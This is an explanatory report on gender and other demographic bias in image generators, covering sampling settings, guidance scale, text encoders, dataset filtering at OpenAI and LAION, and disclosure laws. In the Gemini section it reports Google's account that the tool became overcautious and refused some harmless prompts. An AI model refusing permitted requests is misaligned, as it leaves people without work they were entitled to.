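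An auditor could therefore divide the training images by caption as well as by source, for example by separating each agency's pictures of engineers into those with and without gender clues in their captions. Choosing the groups before looking at the generated images is safer, because with enough ways to select captions, one will match almost any proportion found in those images. The language model used to find captions similar to a prompt also has its own biases.

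Comparing shares is a quick way to find groups worth testing, but it cannot replace the test. In the earlier audit of ten hospitals, the training labels suggested the wrong hospital. The same could happen with engineers, so the developer would still need to retrain the model with the changed captions, or without the suspected pictures, and count the generated images again.

Output that perfectly matches the training data can still be unacceptable. People type short prompts, and if 10 per cent of the engineers they get are women, the cause makes no difference to them. But it matters to the developer whether the model exaggerated its data or copied the part that resembled the prompt, because in the second case there is good reason to start with the captions.

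## Changes in bias when the training data stay the same

A generator's output also depends on the settings used to generate each picture, on a text encoder with its own training data, and on any later tuning or hidden instructions. Researchers have varied several of these while keeping the original training images fixed. If the share of women among the generated doctors changes in such an experiment, no group of those images can fully explain that share.

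### The number of steps and the added noise

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues trained generators on two deliberately skewed datasets, then varied only how they generated images. Biased MNIST contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In its main version, each digit appears on its usual colour in 90 per cent of the training images. BFFHQ contains faces, and most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The researchers measured bias as the share of generated images that follow the dataset's pattern.

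When the sampling program added fresh noise during denoising, images of both digits and faces were less biased than the training data if it used few steps and more biased if it used many. Without fresh noise, the number of steps made almost no difference to bias in the digits. The noise level falls from 80 to 0 during sampling, and fresh noise added while it was above 40 or below 5 had little effect. In sample pictures, the background colour became recognisable at a noise level of around 15.

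Roos and colleagues suggest that when the training data are skewed, most paths from pure noise to a finished picture lead to a typical result. Fresh noise can move a picture from one path to another. If it moves pictures onto typical paths more often than off them, every noisy step adds to the bias. This explanation is incomplete, because with a perfectly fitted network and very small steps, moves in the two directions would balance and the proportions would stay the same. The extra bias therefore implies some error in the network or the sampling program, but the experiments do not identify that error.

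The researchers also generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using 6 to 250 steps and no fresh noise. The share of men tended to rise with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters, from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. Image quality levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising. Jumps caused by fresh noise cannot explain this result. The researchers hypothesise that large early steps cause numerical errors that push some pictures off their usual course, and that later steps turn these into realistic but rarer pictures.

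The lawyer experiment shows that the bias changed, but without a baseline from the training data it can't show whether the model amplified the bias in that data. It also leaves open which output represents what the model learned. Roos and colleagues argue for generating the output with a very large number of steps, since this solves the generation equations most accurately. An auditor who wants to know what users see should instead use the settings users have.

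### Why guidance can favour either group

The guidance scale, which controls how strongly a picture is pushed towards its prompt, had a similar effect. Bias rose with the scale for faces and for a two-colour version of the digits. It is harder to tell when the faces became more biased than the training data, because the paper gives the training level as 95 per cent in the text but 99.5 per cent in the caption for this experiment. An output of 97 per cent would be amplification if the first figure is correct, but reduction if the second is.

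With ten colours, strong guidance exaggerated the pattern for the digits 0 to 5 but weakened it for 6 to 9. The grey background of the 9 disappeared. Grey is roughly the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes pictures away from the average.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim and colleagues give a more general account. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions for the prompt and for an empty prompt. Treating all pictures of women as alike, and all pictures of men as alike, gives a simplified formula for the result:

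$$O_w = \frac{O_y^{\,w}}{O_\varnothing^{\,w-1}}$$

Here $O_y$ is the number of women per man for the prompt without guidance, $O_\varnothing$ is the same ratio for the empty prompt, and $O_w$ is the ratio at guidance scale $w$. A scale of 1 means no guidance, which corresponds to 0 in Ho and Salimans's formula.

Suppose that, without guidance, 55 per cent of the people a model generates for an occupation are women. If the empty prompt gives 50 per cent women, a guidance scale of 3 raises the occupation's share to about 65 per cent. If the empty prompt gives 61 per cent, the same scale lowers it to about 43 per cent. The share falls in the second case because women, although the majority for the occupation before guidance, are less common there than in the model's pictures of people in general.

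Kim and colleagues found signs of this in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, a newer open model. They compared low and high guidance scales using four prompts for each of 25 occupations. As the scale rose, the share of women tended to fall in occupations that started below about 61 per cent women in Stable Diffusion 3, or 63 per cent in FLUX.2. Shifting the empty prompt's encoding towards men lowered these thresholds to 52 and 50 per cent.

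The developers have not published these models' training data, so the reason an empty prompt tends to produce images of women is unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest it may be a by-product of rebalancing the data or the training objective. If so, adding pictures of women to the training data could reduce the share of women in many occupations at the guidance scales people normally use.

In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues separated the effect of guidance from that of the diffusion model. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20 per cent for one digit to 80 per cent for another. Without guidance, the generated shares were within about 2 percentage points of the training shares. The researchers then used an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the pictures. One classifier trained on the original colours and another trained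 on reversed colours pushed the same diffusion model's output in opposite directions, so the diffusion model's training data alone could not have determined the direction.

### Auditing more than one guidance scale

Kim and colleagues split the total bias into a part that depends on the scale and a part that does not:

$$Q_w - T = (Q_w - Q_{\text{ref}}) + (Q_{\text{ref}} - T)$$

$Q_w$ is a group's share at scale $w$, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is its share at a reference scale, and $T$ is the target. The first part is the guidance bias, and the second is the model bias. The split depends on the reference scale, so an auditor has to report which one was used.

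In images from FLUX.2, the share of women for an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales of 1 and 5. In a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for fairness at a scale of 7.5, the share still varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. StayFair, a method that adjusts the empty prompt for each occupation, reduced this to 9.4 points.

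Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose judging a model by its worst result over a fixed set of scales. They use CLIP to score how masculine each person looks, average the scores at each scale, and measure the distance from 0.5. The margin of error for the largest distance is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

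for $K$ scales, $N$ samples at each and a confidence level of $1-\alpha$. With eight scales, 1,000 samples each and 90 per cent confidence, it is about 0.05. The audit finds a violation if the whole interval lies above a tolerance of 0.10, and is inconclusive if the interval includes the tolerance. The table gives the intervals for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair | Verdict for both |
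|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37–0.47 | 0.16–0.26 | Violation |
| Librarian | 0.41–0.51 | 0.34–0.44 | Violation |
| Scientist | 0.07–0.17 | 0.04–0.14 | Inconclusive |

StayFair helped most with lawyers, but it is designed to stop the proportions from changing with the scale, not to make them equal.

To save time, Rahman and colleagues trained a small network to predict how the masculinity score develops during generation, without generating the image. The network takes 0.26 seconds per sample instead of 5.04. In 18 of 24 combinations of prompt and scale, its predictions were no further from the real scores than two random resamples of the real scores might be from each other. But training and validating the network took 7,600 full generations per prompt, compared with 8,000 to measure eight scales directly. The method therefore saves much time only when the auditor needs many more samples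 for the same prompt. The intervals in the table also exclude the network's errors, and in one case its predicted scores differed from the real ones by 0.093 on average.

### The text encoder and hidden instructions

*LightFair* (2025) compared encodings of 80 occupations from CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses, with encodings of male and female pictures. "CEO" was closer to the male pictures and "nurse" to the female ones, and occupations with a larger gap between the two tended to produce pictures more skewed by gender. Fine-tuning only the text encoder lowered a measure of gender imbalance from 0.73 to 0.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 for version 2.1. *FAIRT2V* (2026) found a similar link for 16 occupations in video generators and concluded that the text encoding was the main source of bias.

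These results show that changing the encoder can change the bias, but not that the encoder caused it. Suppose the encoder's representation of "doctor" were gender-neutral and the image network had learned from web photographs to draw doctors as men. Moving that representation towards "woman" would still produce more women. A better test would train the same image network on the same captioned images with two different encoders. *LightFair* reports that the image network amplified the encoder's skew in the six occupations it examined, so both components probably contribute.

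Many newer generators use a large language model to encode the prompt and give it hidden instructions, called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight generators and found more demographic skew in the four that use such a model. The eight also differ in their training images and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language model.

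Removing the hidden instructions is a cleaner experiment, because every trained part of the system stays the same. Doing so weakened the gender associations in the encoded prompts and reduced bias in the pictures. The researchers also had the language model turn its encodings of neutral prompts back into words. The resulting text often contained gendered terms, and its demographic attributes matched those in the pictures 64 per cent of the time. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since certain groups dominate both the text and the pictures. An auditor who examined only the training images would still miss the effect of a few sentences of instructions.

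### Where in the network the bias appears

Other researchers look for the parts of a finished network that produce a bias. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a method called DiffLens. It first uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites one layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then scores each feature's contribution to a property such as apparent gender:

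$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $s_i'$ is its baseline strength, and $F$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a given subject, such as a man. The integral averages the gradient as all the features move from their baselines to their actual strengths. The highest-scoring features included ones for short hair, moustaches and a head turned to the side.

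Adjusting such features changed the ratio of men to women in a face generator's images from about 3:7 to 7:3. In Stable Diffusion, it reduced the distance from an equal gender split for four occupations from 0.564 to 0.046. For a single occupation, that would be a change from about 90:10 to 53:47.

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev that most affect the gender or race of the person pictured. They generated two pictures from the same starting noise, using prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. They then copied one layer's output from the second run into the first and measured how much closer the first picture came to the second. A few layers had much more effect than the rest. On FLUX.1-dev, steering those layers raised a gender balance score, where 1 means an equal split, from 0.084 to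 0.600.

The evidence that bias is concentrated in these layers is weaker. On Stable Diffusion 3, steering the selected layers raised the score from 0.113 to 0.597, but steering random layers raised it to 0.430, which is almost two-thirds of the same improvement. The search also used prompts that named a gender or race, so it may have found the layers that respond to the word "female". Those may not be the layers where a neutral prompt for a doctor starts to produce a man.

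DiffLens, which locates bias within the network, tests how the output would change if someone altered a feature in the finished model. Data attribution instead estimates how the output would change if the model had learned from different images. A feature for short hair could be the immediate cause of a skew, while the network learned that feature from thousands of photographs from many agencies. Turning the feature down might make the output fairer, but it would not show which agency's photographs to replace.

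### Gemini's images of historical figures

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people after users complained about historical inaccuracies. According to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024), the app had produced racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white versions of the US Founding Fathers.

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini's image feature used the Imagen 2 model, and Google had tuned it to show a range of people for general requests, such as a picture of football players. Raghavan wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

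Web images alone probably don't explain these pictures, since historical images of Nazi soldiers and the Founding Fathers overwhelmingly show white men. An auditor who searched the original training set for the source of a Black Nazi soldier might find images that taught the model to draw the uniform and the face, but not the reason it combined them.

Google didn't explain in its post what the tuning involved. It could have included further training on selected images. Data attribution might still help in that case, if the auditor had those images too. If the tuning consisted of instructions that rewrote users' prompts, removing training images would be the wrong remedy. The post is also the company's own account and includes no experiment with the tuning switched off.

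### What to hold fixed and what to report

To measure the effect of removing a group of images, an auditor should run the original and retrained models with the same prompts, system prompt, text encoder, empty prompt, sampling program, number of steps, added noise and random seeds. Any later tuning should follow the same procedure for both models. If the tuning data contain images from the group, the auditor has to decide whether to remove those as well, and report the decision.

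The effect of removing data can depend on the guidance scale, so measuring it at one scale isn't enough. Suppose that, without guidance, 40 per cent of generated doctors are women and the empty prompt gives 50 per cent women. By the simplified formula above, a scale of 3 lowers the share of women doctors to about 23 per cent. A developer then removes a collection of fashion photographs that contains no doctors. Without guidance, the share of women doctors stays at 40 per cent, but the empty prompt now gives 40 per cent women. At a scale of 3, the share of women doctors therefore rises from about 23 to 40 per cent.

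The fashion photographs therefore have no influence on the share without guidance, but an influence of −17 percentage points at a guidance scale of 3. An auditor would miss this influence by testing only without guidance, or by examining only the training pictures of doctors.

The audit should test the product's default guidance scale, a low scale and the highest one that users can choose, and report the share of women in the pictures at each. It should also state how the software numbers its scales, since "1" can mean no guidance in one program and some guidance in another. Rahman and colleagues recommend that the developer give the auditor the seeds, sampler settings and a record of which model produced the pictures. For a commercial system, the auditor also needs the hidden instructions and any rewritten prompts, or at least a way to run the generator without them.

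## Reports from released systems

Some organisations have inspected or changed web-scale training sets and reported the results. Their reports include fewer measurements than the laboratory experiments, but cover hundreds of millions or billions of images, far more than most researchers can train on.

### Filtering DALL·E 2's training images

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, a text-to-image generator released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, an OpenAI post from the same year, describes three changes to the data and their effects.

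OpenAI first removed violent and sexual images from the training data. It trained classifiers to find them, starting from a few hundred examples of images to remove or keep, and then had people label the harder cases. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, because a developer can train a model on more images later but can't easily undo what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the company's content policy.

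To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on all the images and the other on the filtered set. This is leave-one-group-out retraining, with the removed images as the group. The model trained on the filtered set generally produced less explicit and violent content when prompted for it, as intended, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on all the images produced more men than women, and the one trained on the filtered set produced almost only men.

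The violent and sexual images that were removed had apparently made the output less male. An auditor trying to find out why a model generated women executives would probably not have started with those images. OpenAI suggests that the web data may show women more often in sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

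OpenAI also counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up about 48 per cent of their combined uses after it. That change of 2 percentage points seems too small to explain why the generated executives went from mostly men to almost all men. The filters may have removed a larger share of business pictures of women than of pictures of women in general, or the guidance scale may have exaggerated a small shift. Chance may also have contributed, since OpenAI describes only one model of each kind and doesn't report how many people were generated.

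### Reweighting the images that remained

The second change gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training loss on every dog picture restores the balance, as if each of those pictures appeared twice.

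With real data, nobody has to choose the categories by hand. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of image $x$ was

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so the weight restores their original share. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up only the broad kinds of image that the filter made rarer. A more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule.

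After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1 per cent of their original values. OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier. This test increased the influence of a group of images, those with raised weights, instead of removing a group. The evidence is weaker than for the filter because OpenAI did not report a control in which the same model was fine-tuned for equally long without the weights. Further training on the same skewed data probably would not have made women reappear in the generated images, but the control would have shown whether it did.

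The weights were meant to make the filtered data resemble the unfiltered data, in which most chief executives were probably men. They therefore countered only the bias that the filter had added, not the bias that was already there. Weighting also can't help if a filter removes every image of some kind, because there are none left to give more weight.

### Removing duplicates

The third change concerned copying. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 prompts taken from the training captions and compared each with the matching training image. A few hundred, less than 1 per cent, were true copies. Almost all of these copies were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training set. One was a drawing of a clock that appeared repeatedly with the hands in different positions.

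OpenAI removed the near-duplicates by keeping one image from each set of similar ones. Checking every pair of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so the company sorted the images into clusters and compared only those in the same cluster. On a sample of the data, this method found 85 per cent of the duplicate pairs with one clustering. Using five different clusterings raised the figure to 97 per cent, because duplicates separated in one clustering are often together in another.

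This removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI trained one model on the full data and one on the reduced data, again with the same settings, and repeated the search with 50,000 prompts. It found no copies among the second model's images, even when it compared them with the whole training set. Human judges also slightly preferred the second model's images.

Of the three reports, this one gives the clearest evidence of a cause in the data. Copies are easy to count, and their number fell from a few hundred to none. Since 50,000 trials produced no copies, the true rate for such prompts is probably below 0.006 per cent. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the result, because training for the same number of steps on fewer images repeats each image more often, which should encourage copying.

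The clock pictures are an extreme case of redundancy. An attribution method that scores images one at a time could give each of them a low score, even though together they caused the copying.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion's developers drew their training data from LAION-5B, a web collection of about 5.8 billion links to images, each with a caption. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it the same day.

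LAION (2024) describes the clean-up. Thiel had found 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION compared the dataset with child-protection organisations' lists of digital fingerprints of known images, so it could find matches without opening links or looking at pictures. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, including those Thiel had found. Many of the removed links probably no longer worked. LAION had filtered the dataset before its first release, and it concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough.

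In August 2024, LAION released two cleaned versions of LAION-5B under the name Re-LAION-5B. The first also leaves out about 65 million entries that a broader rule flagged as suspicious. The second leaves out about 176 million, including most sexual content. Researchers must give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either version.

Child sexual abuse material should be removed from a dataset whatever a model learns from it, because it is illegal and each copy harms the children in it. But the number of links to such material doesn't measure its effect on a model's output. A few thousand images among billions might have no detectable influence, or they might have a large influence on a narrow set of prompts. An auditor can't find out by the usual method of comparing models trained with and without the images, because that would mean training a model on them.

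For the same reason, a clean dataset does not prove that a generator is safe. In the experiments with red triangles and smiling men with glasses, models produced combinations that researchers had deleted from the training data. Withdrawing a dataset also does not affect models already trained on it or copies that other people hold. LAION urged everyone with an old copy to delete the affected entries or move to the new release.

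The smaller of the two cleaned versions is a subset of the larger, which has about 111 million more entries. Researchers could train the same generator separately on each version, using only legal material, and measure how the extra entries affect the rate of sexual images for harmless prompts and the share of women for prompts such as "a ceo". This would repeat OpenAI's filter test on data that outsiders can inspect.

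### Hateful captions and larger datasets

Birhane and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAIONs Den*, used a language classifier to estimate how many captions in two LAION collections were hateful, targeted at someone or aggressive. The rate was higher in LAION-2B-en, which has 2 billion entries, than in LAION-400M at every classifier threshold they used. They suspect that LAION drew on lower-quality parts of the web to enlarge the collection. An auditor who uses LAION-400M as a stand-in for Stable Diffusion's training data, as in the comparison of gender shares, may therefore underestimate how much hateful text the model was trained on.

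Birhane and colleagues studied models trained on the two collections. According to a summary by Girrbach and colleagues, when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, some large CLIP-type models became 65 per cent more likely to label Black men as "criminal" and 69 per cent more likely to label Latino men that way. Some smaller models became less likely to do so.

These results don't show that the extra hateful captions caused the increase in the large models, because the two datasets differ in many other ways and the smaller models showed a decrease on the same data. A direct test would train models on two versions of LAION-2B-en, one with only the hateful captions removed and, as a control, one with the same number of ordinary captions removed.

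### Which biases balanced data reduced

OpenAI's weights restored the proportions of an earlier dataset. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the proportions equal instead. They trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, each on a billion image-text pairs. These models don't generate images, but the results are indirectly relevant to image generators because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder.

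The researchers distinguish two kinds of bias in a dataset. Representation bias is the difference between a group's share of the data and a target share, such as half. Association bias measures how strongly belonging to a group goes with a label, such as an occupation:

$$\text{AB} = \max_{k,r}\Big|\,P(y_r = 1 \mid s_k = 1) - P(y_r = 1 \mid s_k = 0)\Big|$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the picture shows someone from group $k$, and $y_r$ is 1 if it shows occupation $r$.

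A dataset can have association bias without representation bias, or the reverse. Suppose it holds 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women, and 80 of the men but only 20 of the women are doctors. The representation bias is zero, but the association bias is 6 percentage points, and 80 per cent of the doctors are men. Deleting 60 of the male doctors would equalise the number of doctors but leave fewer men than women overall. Also deleting 60 women who are not doctors would bring both biases to zero and remove 6 per cent of the data in total.

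The researchers' algorithm, M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching), makes this kind of calculation for many groups and occupations at once. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the image is to stay in the training set, and it chooses the weights to satisfy the constraints as far as possible. In the experiments, M4 dropped about 10 per cent of the images.

Balancing the training data reduced both biases in the trained models, but its timing affected them differently. The researchers measured representation bias by having each model match 8,000 general photographs to either "man" or "woman". This bias depended largely on the data used last, even when that data made up only the final tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that time came first or last.

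A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on balanced data may therefore correct its general preference for men but leave most of the link between men and doctors. The researchers recommend training on balanced data from the start. They tested only models that match images and text, so their findings may not apply to image generators.

Indirect cues made the task harder. A model may link pilots with men even if the dataset has equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines and men appear beside machines in other images. So in some experiments the researchers also removed the correlation between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias but increased association bias, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

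The clearest figures come from a newer kind of model, SigLIP, which the researchers trained on 10 billion examples. They showed it a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test images | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
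|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69 per cent of the time, and 29.9 points means about 65 per cent. Balancing removed between 12 and 28 per cent of the worst association. This version included the indirect cues, so balancing gender and occupation alone might have done better. The researchers conclude that balanced data help but are not enough to make a model fair.

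Balancing also made the CLIP models better at classifying objects but worse at finding the right caption for a picture. The researchers traced both changes to the deleted images, many of which showed people. Most classification tests contain few people, while the caption tests contain many. With SigLIP and better-quality data, both scores rose slightly.

### What European and Californian law require

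OpenAI and Google could run these experiments because they had the data and the models. Outsiders rarely have both, and even the developers of open models such as FLUX.2 have not published the training images. Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

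California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released in 2022 or later that the public in the state can use, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that developers have had to publish a high-level summary on 12 topics since January 2026. The AI company xAI has challenged the law as a violation of free speech and trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend it. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 but had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force for now.

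The table compares what the two laws require with what an attribution needs.

| Information | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; limited detail on private ones; the top 10% of scraped websites by content | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Number of images | One of three ranges, for all sources together | Number of data points; ranges and estimates allowed for changing datasets |
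| Exact share of each source | Not required | Not among the stated topics |
| Individual images and captions | Not required | Not expressly required |
| Filtering | General description of how the developer removed illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Model weights | Not required | Not required |

The European ranges for images are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and over 1 billion. Two training sets in the middle range could differ in size by a factor of nearly 1,000. Developers should also describe the demographic make-up of the data, but only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide.

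Neither law would have required much disclosure about DALL·E 2's filter. Most of the images it removed were probably legal, so the European section on illegal content might not cover them. A Californian summary would have to mention the filtering and its purpose, but not that it made the word "woman" 14 per cent less common.

### What developers have published

The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, had found 39 European summaries by 7 August 2026 and judged that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It gave most of the 38 it assessed a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. None listed the specific websites it had scraped, although the template explicitly requires this.

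The same group's preliminary list of missing summaries, in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and a version of FLUX.2. FLUX.3, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in July 2026, has a summary. In it, Black Forest Labs (2026) describes the text it used as mainly collections of captions for images and videos, "curated for quality", and gives the amount as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The description does not explain what "quality" means, which would matter a good deal for a bias audit because a rule that favours certain captions can change which people the training data pairs with the word "doctor".

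The Californian disclosures are similarly broad. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An auditor can't learn from these categories which sources OpenAI used to train an image generator, or how many pictures of doctors each source contained.

These summaries therefore do not allow attribution. They can help an auditor choose groups, because the auditor can download and inspect a public dataset once they know the developer used it. The missing lists of websites would also help, by letting the auditor separate news sites from stock-photo agencies. But to estimate influence, the auditor would still need the images, their captions and the training procedure.

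### Checking an attribution that someone else computed

A developer could calculate attribution scores and publish only those, but it might have reason to understate the influence of a particular source. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a way for an auditor to check such scores with much less computation than calculating them takes.

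The obvious way to check the scores is to train models on a few random subsets of the data, as for the LDS, and measure the error in the scores' predictions. The number of models needed does not depend on the size of the dataset, but a dishonest developer can still pass the check.

In the earlier example of three data sources, A, B and C, the scores that best predict the share of men when every subset is equally likely add 18.75 percentage points for A, 18.75 for B and −6.25 for C. Their typical error is 3.75 points because fixed scores cannot capture the overlap between A and B. If the developer halves all three scores, the typical error rises to 7.8 points. An auditor who accepts any typical error below 10 points would approve the false scores and believe that A and B had half their real influence.

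Karchmer and colleagues therefore compare the submitted scores with the best possible ones. If $\text{MSE}(a)$ is the average squared error of scores $a$, the auditor accepts them only if

$$\text{MSE}(a) - \min_{w}\text{MSE}(w) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The auditor needs to know the smallest possible error without calculating the best scores, and a method by Saunshi and colleagues makes this possible. It compares the behaviour $f$ of models trained on pairs of subsets, $x$ and $x'$, that overlap to a chosen degree $\rho$:

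$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,f(x')] = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots$$

$B_0$ comes from the average behaviour and $B_1$ from the separate effects of the data sources. The later terms come from interactions between the sources, which no set of fixed scores can predict. Measuring the left-hand side at a few small values of $\rho$ gives estimates of $B_0$ and $B_1$. At $\rho = 1$ the two subsets are identical and the left-hand side is the sum of all the terms, so subtracting $B_0$ and $B_1$ from it leaves the smallest possible error.

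This takes many training runs, so the protocol gives most of them to the developer. The auditor sends a list of random subsets and seeds. The developer trains a model on each and returns the models and scores. The auditor secretly picks some of the subsets, repeats the training, and rejects everything if a model doesn't match. If the models match, the auditor uses the returned models to estimate and compare the two errors.

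Suppose the developer has to train 4,600 models and the auditor repeats the training of 460 of them. If the developer falsified 1 per cent of the models, the auditor would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. A developer who falsified fewer might escape detection, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that a small enough number of false models can't change the estimate by much. The guarantee holds even against a developer with unlimited computing power.

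### Whether the protocol would suit a bias audit

The auditor's work grows quickly with the precision required, but not with the size of the dataset. Leaving out constant factors, the number of repeated runs is $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The figures of 4,600 and 460 are for a risk of 1 per cent and a tolerance of 0.1.

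For a property such as the share of women, measured from −1 (none) to 1 (all), that tolerance allows predictions to differ from the best possible ones by about 16 percentage points on average. Reducing this to 5 points requires a tolerance of 0.01 and about 46,000 repeated runs. Fewer runs are enough if the auditor knows in advance that the share can vary only within a narrow range, but nobody could train a large image generator thousands of times for an audit.

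The protocol is most useful when there are many items to score, such as a million images. An audit of ten stock-photo agencies has only 1,024 possible subsets, and measuring the effect of leaving out each agency in turn takes 11 training runs. The developer could do those runs with seeds that the auditor chose, and the auditor could repeat two or three at random. Two or three checks could easily miss a single false result, so the auditor should always repeat the runs on which the conclusion depends.

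Repeating a run also requires the training images, which neither the European nor the Californian summary provides. The protocol starts from a dataset both sides have agreed on. If the developer hands over a different dataset from the one used for the released model, the scores can pass every check and still describe the wrong model. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the training set when the model comes out would make a later substitution easier to detect. LAION already had fingerprints of its images from 2023, originally meant to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset, and used them to find the links it had to remove.
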